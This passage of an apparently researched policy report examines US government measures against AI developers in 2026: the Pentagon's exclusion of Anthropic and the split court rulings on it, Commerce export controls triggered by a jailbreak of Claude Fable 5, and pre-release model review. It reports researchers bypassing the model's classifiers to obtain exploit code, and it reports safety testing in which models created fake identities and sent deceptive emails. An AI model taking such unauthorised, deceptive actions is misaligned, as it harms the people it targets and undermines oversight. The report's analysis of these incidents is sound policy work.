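| Main procedural check | Notice to congressional committees, with a discussion of milder measures | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which an agency can delay if the need is urgent |
| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |

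Under both laws, the department can refuse to contract with a supplier and exclude it from subcontracts for the relevant government work. Neither law lets the defence secretary forbid contractors to deal with that supplier in their other business. The government's lawyers conceded in California that Hegseth's order forbidding this had no statutory basis.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue twice because only the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, can hear a challenge under section 4713. It filed both cases on 9 March.

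In California, Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. She left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means. The government appealed on 2 April but did not seek an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic. On 8 April three judges declined to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while they considered the case. They thought Anthropic's petition raised "novel and difficult questions", including what counts as a supply-chain risk (NTD, *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*). But they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military supplies during a war (case summary, Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic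 PBC v. United States Department of War*). At the hearing on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*, 2026).

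#### The California judgment of 27 August

Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on almost every claim, holding that:

- The government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public.
- It had violated the Fifth Amendment by giving the company no warning and no chance to respond beforehand, although nothing made the matter urgent.
- Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252, which covers covert sabotage by an adversary and not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms.
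- The department had not followed the required procedure. Its letters to Congress discussed no milder measures, and the risk assessment came from Emil Michael, the official who was negotiating the contract, when the rules required one from the under secretary for intelligence.

Lin held that Anthropic had not proven one of its claims, that Trump had no constitutional authority to tell agencies to stop using a company's products. She blocked agencies from carrying out his order because it was retaliatory and denied Anthropic due process. A president with a better reason and a fairer procedure might therefore be able to give a similar order.

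#### The Washington ruling of 25 September

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk under section 4713. He gave three reasons. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude. Those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. And a recent dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad had left the department unsure that Claude would work as needed.

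Katsas wrote that the department therefore "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority held that telling Anthropic promptly after the decision and then hearing its objections satisfied due process.

Henderson dissented, arguing that section 4713 did not authorise the exclusion. She would have decided the case in Anthropic's favour on that basis, so she did not address the free-speech claim.

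The two rulings on what counts as a supply-chain risk are compatible because the statutes use different words. One covers acts by "an adversary", which hardly describes a supplier that openly limits its own product. The other covers acts by "any person", which includes such a supplier, and training a model to refuse certain tasks might count as a way to "manipulate" it. It is unclear whether Congress intended that reading. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argued that the majority took key meanings from a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

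#### What is in force

The section 4713 exclusion remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems, refuse to contract with Anthropic and bar the company's products from contractors' work for the department. The section 3252 designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings are not in force, because Lin ruled against all three and refused to delay her injunction even for a week. A higher court could still reverse her rulings.

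The exclusion might not last either. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive, which is suggestive but a small sample.

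### Reliance or punishment

The government's best argument is that armed forces plan operations around their equipment and need to know it will work when they use it. A supplier that can decide which missions its product is suitable for has a say in those missions, even if its judgement is good. Michael told the California court that in a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the prohibitions. No commander would want to make that call in the middle of an attack. Hegseth described the arrangement as "veto power" over military operations, and a government that answers to voters has a fair claim to make such decisions itself.

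This is a good reason to buy from someone else, and Anthropic did not contest the department's right to do so. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers. The dispute is over whether the department also had reason to fear sabotage, and its evidence for that was thin.

Michael first told the court that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. Anthropic replied that once the department has installed a model, the company cannot access it, see what users type into it, or change it without supplying a new model, which the department tests before use. The government did not rebut this. A week later Michael spoke only of the risk from future updates, and the government's lawyers eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin accepted that many suppliers could hide an unwanted function in an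 update if they wanted to, but the government had not explained why Anthropic was more likely than the others to want to.

The incidents behind the Washington ruling also look weaker in Lin's account. In one, Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute over the foreign operation began when an Anthropic executive raised questions with a software vendor about Claude's use in it. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use.

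The department's behaviour is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The following month, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model.

Weak evidence of sabotage does not prove that the government was punishing speech, and the majority in Washington had a serious answer to that charge. Katsas, as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), relied on the timeline. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a large contract. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons.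 It acted only when Anthropic finally refused the clause. Katsas concluded that the refusal, not the company's opinions, had caused the exclusion.

The timeline is good evidence that the department would have left Anthropic alone if it had signed, but it does not rule out that criticism made the department's reaction more severe. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown, and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance" and "virtue-signaling" in his post. The courts were also judging different measures. Katsas had to explain only the exclusion from Pentagon work, which follows fairly naturally from a failed negotiation. Lin also had to consider the attempt to cut Anthropic off from private customers and the ban on use by agencies such as the Treasury, which had no part in the dispute over weapons.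 Retaliation explains those two steps better than a disagreement over a clause does.

On either reading, the government used the power because of a dispute over contract terms. The department complained that Claude might refuse too much, and neither court described any harm that Claude had done or was about to do to the public.

That makes the case poor evidence for Trump's statement. The "bad, or potentially bad" thing Anthropic did was to keep two limits on the use of its model, and the government responded by trying to remove them. Trump could reply that a military tool that fails in battle is itself dangerous, and that the exclusion prevented this. That is the most favourable description of what happened, but it concerns the safety of troops who depend on Claude, whereas the people Trump was answering in September were worried about AI that acts against human wishes.

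The Washington ruling could discourage safety work. If training a model to refuse some tasks can count towards a finding of supply-chain risk, every frontier developer could face one, because they all do this. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warned that the ruling widens the range of conduct that can lead to exclusion and leaves contractors uncertain.

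### How far the power reaches

The designation can check only what AI companies sell to the government or supply for its work, not what they build. Anthropic announced Mythos, whose hacking abilities alarmed the administration, on 7 April, five weeks after Hegseth's determination. Neither statute gave officials any say in the model's training or release. The designation would not affect the hypothetical Northgate, which has no federal contracts.

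Within those bounds, officials can act before anyone is hurt. The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion because of what Anthropic might do to future versions of Claude, and the department did not have to show that the company had tampered with anything. This supports the part of Trump's claim about "potentially bad" conduct, but only when the government is protecting its own systems.

One official makes the decision, and here the official who assessed the risk was also negotiating the contract. The courts can review the decision, but slowly and, in Washington, with great deference. Almost seven months passed between Hegseth's determination and the D.C. Circuit's ruling, and the exclusion applied throughout. Lin's injunction came sooner and limited the damage. Anthropic had estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion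 dollars of its 2026 revenue.

The government has now used the power against a leading American developer and won an appeal, so other companies have reason to take the next threat seriously. Some of the effect goes beyond what the law requires. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised government contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Contractors that stop will be doing voluntarily much of what Hegseth had no authority to order.

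## The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two most capable models, and within hours the company switched both off for everyone. Trump's boast of having restrained the company was based on this order as well as on the Pentagon's designation. The order is the strongest evidence for his claim because it took models away from hundreds of millions of people, whereas the designation had left the public free to use Claude.

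### From Mythos to Fable

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April. The model was so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company thought it too dangerous for general release and gave it only to a small group of partners. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, counts the announcement among the reasons the administration rethought its hands-off policy on AI. Anthropic and the government tried at first to limit access. Experts soon concluded that other developers, including some in China, had similar abilities or would have them before long.

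On 9 June, a week after Trump signed an executive order on voluntary government testing of new models, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They are the same model underneath, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. A jailbreak, or way around those safeguards, could therefore give anyone the abilities Anthropic had been holding back since April.

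Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of them. They prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Their report reached the government, which contacted Anthropic on the Friday. In several calls with officials, Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A source familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing earlier about a threat to national security.

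Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator in the contract dispute, gave the government's version in October. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reports Michael as saying that Anthropic refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours. The two versions are fairly consistent: the government asked Anthropic to pull back the model, the company argued, and a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 that afternoon.

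### Eighteen days of talks

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the following Monday, and Lutnick held regular calls with the company. On 26 June he sent a second letter, which let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, but kept the export controls on Fable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirement if circumstances changed.

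A third letter, on 30 June, ended the requirement for both models. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations while Anthropic negotiated wider access.

Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also stops harmless programming requests more often. It also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, put staff and computing power into joint research, and work towards a common industry standard. Lutnick wrote on X that the two weeks had gone into ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Anthropic's promises were formally voluntary, but it had just lost its best product for 18 days and had good reason to expect another letter if it broke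 them.

### How a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

The legal route from a trade statute to a worldwide shutdown has five steps.

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president broad authority over exports of "dual-use" items, which have civilian and military uses. Unlike most of the Defense Production Act, it never expires, as Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* notes.
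2. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. They cover goods, software and "technology", which means information required to develop, produce or use an item.
3. Under those rules, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. An engineer in San Francisco who shows a controlled design to a Canadian colleague has, legally, sent it to Canada.
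4. The bureau can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation, and stays private. It has used such letters to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China.
5. Anthropic's letter required a licence before any export of the two models "to any 'foreign person' wherever located", in the wording given by News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The term covers anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, including Anthropic's own staff.

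Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. If it had kept Fable running, any reply to an unidentified user might have been an unlicensed export, subject to the "prompt criminal and civil penalties" threatened in the letter. To comply that day, the company had to shut out Americans too, although the order did not restrict them. Trump's phrase about criminal and regulatory power fits this case well, because a regulatory letter made the ordinary sale of a product a possible crime within an afternoon.

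### The stated grounds

Lutnick's letter relied on two legal grounds. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies them as:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, which allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

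An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used its power over emerging technologies before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

The second ground is much narrower than the order. A risk from Chinese or Russian intelligence would justify keeping Fable from China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreigner in every country. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis, but found no precedent for basing a worldwide requirement on such a finding. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out that earlier letters usually concerned particular buyers. The government could reasonably reply that a ban limited to two countries would be easy to evade, since a spy can pose as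 a customer in Canada, but it did not make this argument in the letter.

The department did not publish the letter, which became public when Bloomberg printed it on 16 June. Readers still could not learn which military use the department feared or how it had tested the model. The letter also set no threshold that another developer could use to judge when its own model had become too dangerous to offer abroad.

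Two Democratic and two Republican House members asked for most of this on 18 June. Their twelve questions, in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), include whether other public models had the same ability, what evidence supported the finding, and who would decide when access could return.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, gave partial answers at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that such assessments came from the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He confirmed that the order had gone through no interagency review and said that none was required. That may well be right for "is informed" letters, but it is a weaker answer for the power over emerging technologies, because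 the 2018 Act tells the president to set up an interagency process for new controls of that kind.

### Is using a model an export?

Export law had barely covered AI models before June 2026. President Biden's administration wrote a rule putting model weights on the control list, but Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying the rule would have stifled innovation. The department then had to fit Fable into rules written mainly for objects and documents. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the department might be trying to control.

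The weights are the easiest case because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model, so giving them to a foreigner looks like an ordinary transfer of technology. But Fable's weights stay on the servers that run it, and customers never receive them. A control on the weights alone would therefore have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers but not the public's access. Rozenshtein pointed out that it might also have kept some of the people best able to repair the safeguards away from the model.

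Fable's answers might also be subject to export controls. If Fable writes a working attack program for a user abroad, that text might count as information needed to use a controlled cyber weapon. This theory could justify requiring a licence for dangerous answers, but most of Fable's answers have nothing to do with weapons. Justifying a ban on all foreign use depends on showing that Anthropic's filters fail to separate dangerous answers from the rest, which was the point in dispute.

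The letter went further and treated access itself as an export, which contradicted the department's own past statements. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The House evidently saw a gap in the law, because in January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access.

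Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's best reply, distillation. A rival can gradually copy a model by sending it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay finds the reply weak because the regulations already address a similar problem. An engineer can, with effort, work back from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the rules do not treat showing the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. It is hard to see why distillation, which is slower and less certain, should count for more.

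Rozenshtein nonetheless found the legal framework plausible on its face, and more plausible than the Pentagon's designation. He wrote on 15 June, before the letter was public. After its release, most detailed analyses concluded that the claim to control access was new and doubtful.

### Why the courts had little to say

A company that thinks a federal agency has treated it unfairly would normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside decisions that are arbitrary or ignore the evidence. Congress has largely barred such suits over export controls. With two exceptions, Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts the department's work under the 2018 Act from the rules on public consultation and the chapter on judicial review. A National Academies study found the same exemption in the previous export law and argued that more court review would not harm national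 security.

A challenger can still argue that the department exceeded the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution, but cannot ask a judge to decide whether Amazon's jailbreak was serious enough to justify the order, which was the question that mattered most to Anthropic.

The only lawsuit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers. Legion had built its platform on Anthropic's models and employs Canadian developers in Canada. It sued on 23 June, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued that the order exceeded the 2018 Act and that a model's output is protected "informational material". Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, apparently before any judge had considered either argument.

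Anthropic did not join the suit and publicly thanked the administration for its "ongoing partnership". The company had fought the Pentagon in two courts, but here it needed the department's permission to offer its best product again, and talks were quicker than any lawsuit. The controls therefore ended without a ruling on whether they were legal, and the department can make the same claim again.

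### A real danger or a narrow jailbreak

Nobody seriously disputes that the underlying model was dangerous. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. According to David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, whose case for the government Rozenshtein summarises, a trusted partner had shown that the safeguards on such a model could fail. The government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and the company refused. On this account, the order was a reluctant last resort against a company that put its consumer product ahead of safety. A senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) blamed the company's "recklessness".

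The government also acted quickly, which counts in its favour. Acting on a warning, it stopped a public model three days after release, before anyone had reported an attack. An ordinary regulation would have taken months, and a serious jailbreak can spread online within hours. The Center for American Progress, though strongly critical of the administration, conceded that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

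The jailbreak is the weak point in this case. Anthropic said that Amazon's technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could demonstrate the same exploit. If Anthropic is right, Chinese intelligence did not need Fable to do what Amazon's researchers had done.

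Anthropic was judging its own product, and one set of examples cannot show everything a technique might unlock. But the company also reported that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place on the day of the order. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic's position in an open letter.

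A halt of a day or two while specialists checked the jailbreak would be easy to defend. The longer ban is harder to justify, partly because it took the models away from the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing them, and from companies that were using them to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

The lack of a standard is the more lasting objection. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that no developer can yet make a model proof against jailbreaks, so a rule that withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak would halt all new releases. Officials plainly did not intend to apply such a rule to everyone, so they were in practice choosing which jailbreaks and which companies to act on, without saying how. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by a supporter of AI oversight, called export control "the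 fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. Anthropic itself wanted Congress to create such a power, with a process that was transparent and "grounded in technical facts".

Without a published standard, outsiders could not easily tell whether the government was acting out of caution or hostility. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he was right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. The rest of the record fits a security motive better. Two weeks after the order, the government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, and it ended the controls on Anthropic once the company had changed its safeguards and made its promises. If the government had wanted to punish Anthropic, it would have had little reason to let Fable return worldwide in less than three weeks.

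Lutnick later described the outcome in terms of loyalty. Curi (2026), in *Lutnick*, reported on 2 September that he considered Anthropic "back on the right side" with the administration. This may only have been a friendly remark. But a developer studying this case to find out how to keep a model on sale would learn more about relations with officials than about how strong its classifiers must be.

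### What export controls cannot reach

Officials now treat the episode as a precedent. Kessler told the House hearing that companies know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they bypass the administration's voluntary testing. In October Michael agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line.

The power covers only what Kessler calls "dissemination". The rules apply when technology passes to a foreigner, so they do not cover the training of a model or its use by Americans inside the company that built it. The hypothetical Northgate, with no foreign staff, could ignore them. A real frontier developer would find that harder, since most employ foreign researchers. On the strongest reading of the law, the bureau could require a licence before those researchers accessed the weights of an unreleased model. Losing them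 might slow the work badly, but the remaining staff could lawfully continue. The order would also do nothing about a model that broke into other computers by itself, unless its actions involved an export.

The controls could not restrict Kimi K2.7's Chinese developer either. Published software is exempt, so an American company that released a model's weights publicly might have a better defence than one that kept them on its own servers behind classifiers.

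Even in June, Anthropic shut Fable off for Americans only because it could not tell which customers were American, a problem companies can fix. A developer that verified its customers' nationality could respond to the next letter by blocking foreigners and continuing to sell to Americans. An American criminal with a jailbreak could then keep using the model.

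## Government review of new models before release

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, Trump signed an executive order under which developers can let the government examine their most capable models before release. Of the administration's actions, this review comes closest to what worried researchers wanted in September, because it could catch a dangerous model before the public gets it. Participation is voluntary on paper, but critics on the left and the right say that a company cannot really refuse.

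### What the order provides

Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had postponed a signing ceremony because he feared that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Officials had argued for weeks over how restrictive the programme should be and whether to make it mandatory.

The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge. The NSA is the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, and CISA helps defend civilian networks. All three must consult several White House officials and the Commerce Department, whose National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) houses CAISI.

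The order gave these agencies 60 days to do two things. One was to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director then decides which models qualify. The other was to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners";
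- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, although PBS described the review as vetting for up to a month before public release. If a developer gave partners the model a month before the public, the government would get it about two months before the public did.

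The test covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon, or that deceived its own developers, would fall outside the order. Officials have a way to decide which models to review, but the order does not specify what test result should worry them or what they may do about it.

The White House cites section 3(c) when accused of licensing AI. Under that clause, nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials cannot use section 3 to require a licence, but they can still use powers that Congress has granted elsewhere, which section 5 expressly preserves. The export controls on Anthropic therefore did not breach the order, although the Center for American Progress calls them a "stark contradiction" of it. Section 5 also denies developers any enforceable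 rights, so a company whose secrets leaked during a review could not sue under the order.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, covers the AI that the armed forces and intelligence agencies use. It gave officials 120 days to draw up standard methods for testing these systems and to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The partnerships are mainly meant to protect American models, including from distillation by rivals, and could include joint red-teaming and help with vetting staff.

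The memorandum also lets the government threaten companies with the loss of contracts. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with its policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. One policy is that no company should be able to disable a military AI system, or materially change it, without the government's knowledge and approval. The Pentagon had made much the same complaint about Anthropic. The law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that it expected the policies to become contract terms. But the memorandum does not mention review before public release, so declining a review is not in itself a ground for losing a contract.

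### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

OpenAI had its next model ready before the agencies had finished the framework. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked the company to give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. According to Axios, the US government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The previous day, Altman had discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

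A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's results partly support that comparison. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the most powerful version, was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much text. But OpenAI did not rate Sol at its "Critical" level of cyber risk. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself.

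At the government's request, OpenAI opened a limited preview on 26 June for partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". According to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, OpenAI sent officials the names of customers, the officials gave feedback, and only customers with government approval got the model. Altman announced the limited release on X as "bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including network defenders.

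CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source confirmed to Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and late that night the company announced a public launch for 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), dated 8 July, also carries a White House denial. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said, because companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. The official was right about the law. But Smillie's *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself said it had received a green light from government leaders, which suggests the company did not feel free to launch without one.

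Altman said on the day of the launch that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks, but did not say what they were. He thought government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". Thirteen days passed between the preview and the launch, which was fairly quick. It is hard to judge whether the testing made the model any safer without knowing what changed.

A test of hacking ability can also miss bad behaviour, because it does not measure whether a model will keep to the targets it has been given. In July the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations while testing two models. Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. These included creating fake identities on the programming site GitHub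 and sending deceptive emails. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off key safeguards, so ordinary customers were less likely to see such behaviour.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day White House staff went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, and told them the administration would not publish it. Officials also said they would hold a public event later that month to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

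The framework's reported contents come from people whom officials briefed. According to Axios' August *Scoop* (2026), it covers state-of-the-art closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, if they pose a risk to national security. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or what counts as such a risk. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have only limited access. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review and want models as close to release as possible.

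The limit on employees could matter a great deal. Nolan took it to apply to the developer's own staff and noted that earlier proposals for oversight often missed companies' internal use of unreleased models. Nolan also said an unreleased OpenAI model was partly behind the July break-in at Hugging Face. But the limit applies only after a developer hands a model over, and for no more than 30 days. It would never apply to the hypothetical Northgate, which plans no release and tells nobody about its model.

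Leaving out open models is harder to justify. Checking a model before release is more valuable if it is open, because nobody can recall it once people have downloaded it. A company can withdraw a closed model or repair its safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable. The exclusion also covers the models that worry Washington most, from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, though these companies would probably not have volunteered for an NSA review. Some American developers of open models dislike being left out because they fear customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved.

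The government has good reason to keep the hacking test secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to score just below the threshold. This does not justify hiding the definitions, the procedure or the criteria for choosing trusted partners. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that the framework was the rulebook for protecting the public and could not work if only technology companies knew its contents. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wanted a civilian agency to conduct the reviews so that people could see and question its work.

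CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, four days before Trump wrote that the government had all the power it needed. A month later, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) said there was still no public definition of a covered model and no criteria for trusted partners. It also objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposed that federally funded research centres check the assessments and that NIST publish the criteria for partners.

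### What CAISI tests, and with what resources

CAISI evaluates frontier models before release under voluntary agreements and gives developers feedback. It also tests foreign models. On 5 May, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Musk's xAI. CAISI's staff have a good reputation, but according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to them, and no statute sets out CAISI's duties.

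CAISI has about $15 million for the year, part of it from a loan. The British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of AI chip time just for an automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and an agency of CAISI's size would struggle to repeat that for every new model. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing that testing needs resources and that it is hard to recruit experts who could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported. The gap between the two institutes shows in OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable, which both list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI.

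The administration has also weakened its own testers. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In May the Commerce Department took details of the new agreements off its website without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, and Senator Budd, a Republican, urged the White House in a letter to let it publish the research (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

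It is unclear how much CAISI's findings affect decisions. Kessler credited CAISI with the assessments behind the export controls. Transformer, however, reported that CAISI's evaluations seemed to have little influence and that the outcome depended on a struggle among people with access to the president. CAISI's reported praise for Anthropic's safeguards fits Transformer's account better than Kessler's.

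### Licensing without a statute

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though it concedes that no single step created one.

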